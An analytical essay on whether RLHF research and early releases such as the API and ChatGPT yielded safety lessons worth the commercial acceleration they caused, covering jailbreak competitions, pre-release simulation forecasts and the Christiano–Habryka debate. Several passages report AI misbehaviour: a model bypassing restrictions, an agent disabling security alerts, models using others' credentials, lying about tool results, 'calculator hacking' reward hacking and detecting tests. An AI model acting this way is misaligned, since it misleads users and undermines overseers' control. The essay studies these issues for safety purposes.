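This is good evidence that a company can't predict on its own what people will do with a language model. But it reveals little about RLHF, because GPT-3 wasn't trained on human feedback, so a spammer who used it to write spam didn't expose a flaw in a reward model. OpenAI brought up InstructGPT mainly to show that safety research can be commercially useful, since developers overwhelmingly preferred it to GPT-3. OpenAI also tested novel uses, such as long outputs, with a small number of customers, so the lesson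 about predicting use supports limited trials more than open access.

OpenAI also learned from its customers that the academic safety datasets it used as tests often missed the risks it was seeing. Some covered a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, which can't show what a model will write when it has no set answers to choose from, or prompts unlike anything a customer would type. In response, OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers and used them to filter the training data for later models.

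One comparison in the InstructGPT paper bears more directly on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

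InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because OpenAI had trained it on the same kind of prompts. Even so, researchers who had only academic datasets could have spent years tuning a model on tasks few people wanted done. Collecting prompts from users didn't require a mass-market product, though, since OpenAI collected InstructGPT's while the API still had a waiting list.

### Paid raters and private access

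A developer can give paid raters instructions, ask them to explain a judgement and have them recheck it, but it can't do any of this with a product's user who only clicks a thumbs-up.

Paid raters can't bring problems of their own. A rater judging an answer about chest pain doesn't have the pain and won't act on the advice.

Private access fills part of this gap. GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models both began as private betas, and developers brought their own real tasks to them even though OpenAI capped how much text they could generate and how fast they could send requests.

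But developers aren't a representative sample of the public. Their main uses included copywriting and summarization, and more of the same work would not have revealed that people would confide in a chatbot about their marriages. Readers also saw the model's text through developers' apps, so OpenAI could see what its model wrote for a customer but usually not what happened to the person who read it.

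### Two chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and never released it to the public. DeepMind had divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Study participants talked to Sparrow and judged whether it had broken a particular rule. Some deliberately tried to make it break the rule, and they succeeded 8% of the time. The model DeepMind had started from broke the rules about three times as often when people tried to make it do so.

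DeepMind had already measured how often people could trick Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, without having a chatbot on the market. It also found that Sparrow could follow every rule and still show biases across its answers as a whole, which nobody would notice by marking answers one at a time. The study's weakness is that participants tested only the 23 rules DeepMind had thought of, so the 8% failure rate doesn't cover problems outside those rules.

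Anthropic's first Claude is a more convincing example. The company trained it in 2022 but held it back until the following year. Anthropic's work in 2022, when it wasn't selling anything, produced early evidence of three of the seven failures in the table.

Anthropic could learn without customers because it had a model about as capable as those its competitors were selling, and training such a model costs a great deal. Its investors presumably expected products eventually. It also held its model back only until the best public models had narrowed the gap. Its example shows that a laboratory can learn this way for a year, but doesn't establish that one could do so for ten.

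### Prizes

A developer can't easily identify good attackers to hire, but a prize lets them come forward on their own. In early 2025 Anthropic reported the results of two competitions to break its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on examples that AI models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

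In the first competition, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make a prototype answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, which was a serious flaw.

Anthropic fixed that and in February 2025 opened a new version to the public for about a week. In total, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, nearly eight times the number of attacks Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in 2022. Four participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, which is very little for a company training frontier models.

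The competitions came close to what the public did to ChatGPT in 2023, except that the attackers were working on a demonstration, so a successful attack harmed nobody. But everyone was trying to get answers to the same few questions about dangerous weapons, so Anthropic learned nothing about failures that people run into by accident. Many of the entrants had also probably developed their skills on released chatbots, so a prize offered in the autumn of 2022 would have attracted people with much less practice.

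### Staff, outside assessors and AI auditors

In 2026, OpenAI's own staff were the first to see its long-running model bypass restrictions. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, but it could pause the model without affecting any customers. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no further serious attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Staff use is a good way to find failures like this one because employees give agents long, difficult jobs and access to real systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) gives another example. A user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. A developer would be unlikely to write a test for that in advance.

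OpenAI also warned that its findings from internal use may not generalise, because they reflect how its researchers work. Safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next, and monitors miss some behaviour. An engineer debugging code won't discover how the model treats a lonely 15-year-old. Staff did sense that something was off about GPT-4o in 2025, but they tested it only briefly, and probably few of them needed its advice.

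A company can also give outside researchers access to its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would give deep access to the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, would examine selected models, some unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behaviour, to find out whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire would study models during training.

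The company decides what these assessors can see. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. Before both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack, some employees had noticed a problem that decision-makers didn't act on. Assessors who can't hear from such employees lose one of the main advantages of working inside the company.

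AI models can also do some of the searching for failures. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch how the model reacts and try something else. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These audits suit failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But because the auditors build situations to provoke misbehaviour, their successes don't show how often it will happen in ordinary use.

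### Simulating a release

Frequency is what developers have most needed users for. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published a way of estimating it before release. The idea is to take conversations that people had with the current model and see what the next model would have said. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

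1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a list of misbehaviours, with an AI grader for each, and count how many replies show them. These rates are the forecast.
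5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare.

OpenAI removed account details and identifiable information from the conversations before using them. It included only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and it left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

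To score a forecast, the researchers divided the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies scores 2 if the real rate is either 10 or 40. Selected results for GPT-5.4 show how much the accuracy varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

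| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation predicted the change in the first row almost exactly. Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing their results, became about three times as common from one model to the next. The forecast in the last row was seriously wrong. Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, was predicted to fall sharply, but its real rate more than tripled.

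In OpenAI's headline result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests. These percentages are based on only 13 cases across three releases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the usual tests seven. The cases include only kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

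The simulation looks better than the usual tests, but by less than 92% against 54% suggests. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models gave unsafe answers in those tests, so the prediction was no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the usual tests seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual tests 16.

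If OpenAI had just assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, its forecasts would have been about as good overall. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was no better. Its advantage was clearer among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed a lot, where it came closer for eight. Developers care most about these large changes, but they can't know in advance where they will occur.

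To guard against hindsight, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They revised these after the release because they had improved their method, but fixed the final version before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. By their analysis, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, and without these the worst error would have been about 2.5. If that is right, better engineering should make the simulation more accurate.

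The method could also reveal failures that nobody had predicted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit would have found it before release. This result is promising, but they established it afterwards and for only one fairly common behaviour, so the method does not yet have a track record.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99–100% of conversations from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should therefore be less able to mislead its developer. OpenAI has since cautioned that mistakes in a simulated tool's responses can still reveal the test, and that models are getting better at noticing them.

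Tools are a problem because an agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. If OpenAI let an unreleased model do this on live systems, the simulation could cause the harm it was meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of earlier responses. When an AI judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

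A simulation like this would probably have helped in April 2025. OpenAI already had an enormous number of conversations with earlier versions of GPT-4o. If it had replayed a sample with the new version and asked an auditor what had changed, the flattery should have been visible before the new version was available to 500 million people. The test would have required records of past use, but it wouldn't have exposed anyone to the new model.

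### Conversations from volunteers

But a simulation needs records of real conversations, so it can't help a company release its first chatbot more safely, only later ones. Even OpenAI's usual tests, which the simulation outperformed, consisted of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

The public dataset WildChat offers a partial way round this. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website, and in return users explicitly agreed to let them collect the conversations and publish them without identifying details. This produced about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

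Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent records. For a misbehaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, errors of these sizes mean a forecast of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with OpenAI's records. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

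That is better than there was much reason to expect from conversations two or three years old. WildChat's users had volunteered to share what they wrote, so they probably left out their most private troubles. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that the approach worked much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as for other misbehaviour.

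WildChat doesn't show that researchers could have managed without products altogether, because it used two commercial models and people presumably came to the site because ChatGPT had made them curious. But collecting the conversations required only the models, a website and people's consent. OpenAI or Anthropic could have done the same in 2022 with an unreleased assistant, by offering tens of thousands of volunteers a year of free use if they agreed to let researchers read their conversations.

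An open study with volunteers would have been slower than launching ChatGPT and would have missed some of what hundreds of millions of people later revealed, but it would have given researchers most of the lessons in the table, including which harmless questions an assistant refuses. ChatGPT's release is harder to justify against such a study than against testing by staff and contractors, which is the comparison its defenders usually make. OpenAI has never explained why an open study wouldn't have been enough.

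### Rare failures and slow ones

Finding rare failures still takes a very large number of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one case.

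If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 80 times a week. Releasing the product could reveal the failure, because some of the people affected might report it. That is an acceptable way to learn about rude answers, but not about conversations that end in a death, which are the rare failures developers most need to find. Auditor agents and specialist testers are a better way to find those, even though they can't cover everything.

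Slow effects are also difficult because the simulation replaces a single reply in a conversation the user had with a different model. It can't show where the conversation would have gone if the new model had been there from the start, or whether the user would have come back every night for three months. The researchers tried simulating several turns, which did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But their graders marked individual replies, so they could miss dependence that builds up through replies that each look kind.

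The forecast from replaying old conversations was that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT-5.2. In real use, it did so about two and a half times as often. A fault in the simulation might have caused the error, and assuming no change would also have missed the rise. Still, the result should discourage anyone hoping to manage this harm by replaying old conversations.

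Having a product doesn't solve this problem either. In 2022, nearly two years after it opened its API, OpenAI admitted that its internal studies of its models' social effects "often raised more questions than answers". It could see misuse in the text its models produced, but had no good way to measure how that text affected people.

Researchers could measure these effects in a trial with volunteers, and would probably learn more from it than from watching an uncontrolled release. But a trial could be too small to reveal rare harms. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000 over six months, the expected number of cases among 5,000 users would be 0.5, and researchers would most likely see none. They could still detect more common warning signs, such as people sleeping less or seeing fewer friends, and a developer could act on those without waiting for the crises.

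### OpenAI's stages in late 2026

By November 2026 OpenAI had set up its process to do much of the learning before release. It described three stages. In research, it trains and tests models inside sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, it makes them available more broadly to people and organisations. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI said this slows its releases, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its standards in time.

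Each stage gives the model more access and relies on different protections. In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Models in internal use can reach more of the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and real-time monitoring, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The site also reported that OpenAI can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In Christiano's account of low stakes, the damage a system can do depends partly on how long its developers take to correct it, so the fast cutoff is a real gain if someone notices the problem and gives the order.

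These stages suit the dangers that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because how much damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, and employees' work resembles the work that customers will give it. They are less well suited to sycophancy or emotional dependence, because OpenAI's employees are mostly healthy adults using the model for their jobs. To learn how a new assistant affects people who are lonely, ill or very young, OpenAI would need to run a long trial with volunteers, with suitable protections, before opening the model to everyone.

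## How much early work sped up commercial AI, and whether the learning was worth it

ChatGPT's launch started a race among the largest technology companies. A year-long study with volunteers would have taught OpenAI a good deal about its chatbot without starting one. Whether early use was worth it therefore depends partly on *commercial acceleration*, which is how far early use brought forward investment in AI and progress towards powerful systems. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so every estimate is partly a guess. One of the few public numerical estimates came from an online argument in early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

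### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion spent on making AI more capable. He thought ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" at first. He doubted that the launch had raised even OpenAI's own valuation by $10 billion. He also thought that if people gave this much credit to every important cause, such as Google's leadership or Microsoft's willingness to invest, the credited effects would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain.

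The two men disagreed partly because they meant different things by AI investment. Habryka counted $200–500 billion for 2023, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms like Google. He guessed that the total varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products take off. Attributing $10 billion, or 8–20% of that amount, to the most successful AI product yet released isn't unreasonable.

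Christiano then accepted that the figure might be right, and made a mathematical point in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add, so if 100 such causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is $\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$ billion dollars, not $1,000 billion. A market that varies by $100 billion can therefore have many $10 billion causes.

Adding $10 billion to $200–500 billion is a 2–5% increase. Christiano guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that the launch of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and so did three to five times as much to speed it up. He also allowed for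 a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

Both men suspected that measuring the speedup in weeks left out something more important. Christiano thought it might be the people drawn into the field. Habryka was more worried about Google and Microsoft, which he expected to be less careful than the leading AI laboratories and harder to regulate.

Christiano separately estimated his own effect on AI progress between 2017 and 2020. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about four days. This estimate covers his early work on language models as well as on RLHF, but it leaves out his colleagues. If the rest of the team together had four times his effect, the total would be about three weeks. If all 100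 people had each sped up progress by 0.3%, their combined effect would be about 30%.

### Which guesses matter

Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by Habryka's factor of three to five gives 3–10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from a single guess about where the money went.

The table assumes a total investment of $350 billion, the middle of Habryka's range, and half a week for each extra percentage point, which is roughly Christiano's conversion. Each row changes one input.

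| Input changed | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 weeks |
| Total investment was $150 billion | 3.3 weeks |
| The extra money was four times as effective as average | 5.7 weeks |
| Half of the extra money would have come anyway | 5 days |
| Only RLHF's share counts, and it is half | 5 days |
| Only RLHF's share counts, and it is a tenth | 1 day |

The $150 billion comes from another participant, who thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay, each would need about 55,000 people out of a staff of 100,000 to 200,000. This participant guessed that the big companies would spend about $50 billion in total, and the table adds Habryka's $100 billion for new companies. A lower total makes ChatGPT look worse, because the same $10 billion is a larger share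 of it. But anyone who thinks the total was inflated might reasonably cut the $10 billion too.

The last two rows concern RLHF itself, and they depend on whether ordinary supervised training would have worked almost as well. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Habryka thought good enough conversations would have been much harder to produce. He also thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, including over controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano attributed those chatbots' problems to the weakness of their underlying models.

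The available comparisons don't settle this. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, did somewhat better than the supervised text-davinci-002, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Another participant suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. A company worried about its reputation may care most about the worst answers, which tests of average quality don't measure. Habryka later cited Bing's unruly chatbot as a sign that supervised training couldn't produce a viable product, but his argument relied on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.

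If Christiano is right, the research had little to do with the boom, but this doesn't help justify OpenAI's decision to launch. If the chatbot would have been just as popular without RLHF, it would have brought in just as much money without it.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano thought companies would have developed RLHF without him once it mattered commercially. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano expected that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have built it or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if people had warned him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano replied that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

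Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF at organisations that Christiano hadn't influenced, but there is little from before ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind before DeepMind trained Sparrow. Nearly two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without an independent team producing anything similar. But a company has little reason to reinvent a method that it can read about, so this doesn't show how long reinvention would have taken.

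*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, replied directly to Christiano. It argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that few researchers were working at the cutting edge before ChatGPT. It also warned that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because someone else would soon have caused it, the accelerations would add up.

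Conjecture also claimed that a small step forward early on can have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential. This is true in one case and misleading in another. Suppose capability grows as

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{gt}$$

where $C_0$ is the starting level and $g$ the growth rate. Multiplying $C_0$ by $1+\varepsilon$ brings every later milestone forward by

$$\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{g}$$

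If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 3% brings AGI about 16 days closer, whether the gain comes ten years before AGI or one, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. A permanent 1% increase in the growth rate, however, saves about 36 days if it comes ten years before AGI, but fewer than four if it comes one year before. So the early research did disproportionate damage only if it made the whole field grow faster afterwards, for example by attracting investors and rivals who stayed.

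Christiano thought it would be better to ask how much investment moved forward and by how long. Suppose a boom adds $40 billion a year. A launch that starts the boom three months early adds $10 billion, and one that starts it a year early adds $40 billion. By the table's conversion, those amounts correspond to 1.4 and 5.7 weeks of acceleration. The estimate therefore depends on what Google and other companies would have done if OpenAI had waited.

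### The overhang argument

Christiano thought that even if early work on RLHF sped up commercial AI, a slower start would have gained less time than it seemed to. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer. When they realised their mistake, money and effort would have increased quickly, and progress would have been more abrupt. Safety researchers call progress that is possible but not yet realised an *overhang*. Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending on larger models. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that first produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers can increase spending faster when they start from a lower level.

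He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF. He also thought it was unwise on principle to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

Conjecture objected that nobody can remove an overhang without advancing capabilities. Its example was prompting a model to write a chain of thought, a technique known for a few years mainly to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once the technique became widely known, laboratories began training models to use it, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture argued that progress had been slower before then because so few people knew of it. Conjecture also thought nobody could know in advance which abilities were safe to draw out of a model.

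Christiano also said that later catching up would cancel "most" of the delay, not all of it. If avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI by eight weeks, and catching up would have cancelled three-quarters of that, two weeks would remain. The timing of the catch-up also matters. An abrupt jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have surprised people without putting them in much danger, but the same rush a few years later could have been dangerous. The argument is therefore stronger against suppressing RLHF for a decade than against delaying a product by a year. It also assumes that people will hurry to develop AI when they discover it is more powerful than they thought. They could become more careful instead, though companies' behaviour after ChatGPT gives little reason to expect that.

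### How rivals responded

In March 2023, Prakash (2023) described an arms race in which Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and Google had rushed to release a competing product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly declared a "code red". According to Business Insider (2024), Google put more resources into AI, brought its cofounders back to help with products and merged its two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. A company presentation described a "Green Lane" for approving AI products faster and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. These developments are much what Habryka had feared.

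Pichai has since said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying the chatbot wasn't yet good enough for people to accept from Google. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported him making a similar point, that systems such as LaMDA, Google's conversational model, existed inside the company but weren't reliable enough.

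In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company held back Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race, then released it after OpenAI had started one. He thought "probably the world gained a few months". The delay also probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but didn't think it was "totally clear-cut", since the race began anyway.

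If ChatGPT brought the public chatbot forward by three months, or 13 weeks, Christiano's 2023 estimate of one to four weeks means that 8–31% of the time gained on the product became time gained towards AGI. On the same assumption, Habryka's 2023 estimate of 8–16 weeks means that 62–123% did. A low share makes sense if chip production and research already under way set most of the pace. A share above 100% is possible only if the early launch also sped up later progress, through extra investment and talent. Plenty of both has arrived since 2022, but it's unclear how much would have come three months later anyway.

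Pichai and Amodei also have reasons to remember 2022 as they do. Pichai's version makes Google look careful instead of slow, and Amodei's makes Anthropic look as if it gave up a market for the public good. Google's reaction casts some doubt on the idea that it was about to do the same thing, although it was probably alarmed by ChatGPT's popularity. Anthropic said it was waiting for someone else to go first, so Claude's existence doesn't show that the race would have started when it did without OpenAI.

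OpenAI might have started the boom itself a little later. Christiano expected people's beliefs about language models to catch up with what the models could do by the time GPT-4 came out, which was three and a half months after ChatGPT. But if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the public could have taken longer to notice.

Later investment far exceeded Habryka's $10 billion. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* put the proceeds of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 at $81 billion. But investors in 2026 were buying shares in a company with far better models, and no one can work out what they would have paid if the boom had begun in the spring of 2023. We now know that rivals would not ignore a popular chatbot, but not whether the early work brought the boom forward by a few weeks or a few months.

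### What a week is worth

Christiano also defended the research by arguing that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was no great loss, partly because so little was being done in any week of 2018 to reduce the risks of AI. Critics can reply that if powerful AI arrives a week sooner, people lose the last week of preparation before it arrives, when far more of them may be working on safety with far better models.

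Each side could be right, depending on what limits safety work. Suppose researchers do one unit of useful work a week with the models of 2018 and 100 units a week with the last models before AI becomes dangerous, and that a speedup in 2018 brings every later model forward by a week. If their progress depends mainly on which models they have, they lose one unit of work, because they spend a week less with the weak models and just as long with every later generation. If it depends mainly on how much time has passed, because it takes time to train people, develop theory or pass laws, they lose the 100 units they would have done in the final week before AI becomes dangerous.

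Amodei's recent essays give some idea of how people close to the technology now value extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made "little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

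This supports Christiano's view that time with weak models is worth little. Amodei may be too dismissive of 2023, when his own company was competing to build better models and jailbreaks taught developers something. But he was comparing safety work at two stages of progress, and by his reasoning, losing a week of the GPT-3 era would matter little.

This reasoning doesn't apply if the acceleration continues. If ChatGPT permanently increased investment and competition, it also shortened the later stages, including the one Amodei wants to prolong. It may also have made slowing down harder. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI, Amodei called this "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a two-year lead could have waited much longer.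 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that a leading company has more influence over safety in the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Of the 2023 estimates, four weeks is about 4–8% of Amodei's extra year or two, and 16 weeks is 15–31%. In December 2022, Christiano guessed that concern about serious but subtle risks would delay AI by three to six months. Habryka's 8–16 weeks would cancel between about a third and all of that delay.

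Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, rather than one or two, and probably an international agreement. If he is right, a few weeks lost in 2022 matter less than whether the race has made such an agreement harder to reach.

### The comparison for each decision

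To compare the lessons learned with the weeks lost, the following example measures both in researcher-years of safety work. It uses invented numbers of 50 safety researchers in 2018, 300 in 2022 and 1,000 in the last year before AI becomes dangerous. Losing a week therefore means losing about one researcher-year in 2018, six in 2022 and 19 in the last year. The acceleration from the research ranges from Christiano's four days to the three weeks for his whole team, and the range for the chatbot combines his estimate with Habryka's. Neither estimated the effect of the API, so the example assumes one week.

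| Decision | Acceleration | Cost if the time lost is early | Cost if the time lost is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, 2017–2020 | 4 days to 3 weeks | 0.5–3 researcher-years | 11–58 researcher-years |
| Selling models on the API | 1 week | 6 researcher-years | 19 researcher-years |
| Free public chatbot | 1–16 weeks | 6–92 researcher-years | 19–308 researcher-years |

Ajeya Cotra estimates that the research gave safety researchers perhaps a year's head start. If 20 people used that year, and a quarter of their work was useful because it came early, the gain was five researcher-years. If what they learned about reward models later made 1,000 researchers 1% more productive for a year, that adds ten. The total of 15 easily outweighs the lost time if that time came from 2018. If it came from the end of the timeline, the total outweighs the four days lost to Christiano's own work but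 not the three weeks lost to his team's.

A critic who attributes half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF would blame the research for a much larger speedup, since half of Habryka's estimate is 4–8 weeks, or 77–154 researcher-years at the end. But that assumes that without the early papers nobody would have found the method, or an adequate substitute, in time for a similar product. That's possible, but much less likely than a delay. Christiano thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models in the first place. GPT-3 did more than human feedback to make a commercial chatbot possible, and the lessons of RLHF can't justify the work on GPT-3.

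Both the speedup and the lessons from RLHF were smaller for the API. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3, so only the additional business from models trained on human feedback should count against the decision to sell them. Language model applications were already making hundreds of millions of dollars when Christiano and Habryka argued, but some of that would have come from GPT-3 alone. Most of what OpenAI learned about misuse also came from a model without RLHF. Selling the RLHF models mainly taught OpenAI that customers found InstructGPT less creative, and gave it a much better idea of what people wanted from an assistant. A pilot with a few hundred developers could probably have taught it both while speeding up commercial AI by less than a week. OpenAI began with such a pilot, which is easier to defend than making these models the default for every customer.

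Only the lessons that a large volunteer study would have missed should count in the public chatbot's favour. The best candidates are the lessons from the months of public jailbreaking. If they made those 1,000 later researchers 2% more productive for a year, they were worth 20 researcher-years. That would offset about three weeks of acceleration if the lost time is from 2022, or one week if it is from the end. It wouldn't offset Habryka's minimum of eight weeks, which would lose 46 researcher-years in 2022 or 154 at the end. This comparison leaves out the people whom the product may have harmed and any lasting effect of the race.

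If Google or someone else would have launched a chatbot within months anyway, OpenAI's launch did less harm by speeding up commercial AI. But it also deserves less credit for the lessons, because the public would have jailbroken the other chatbot instead.

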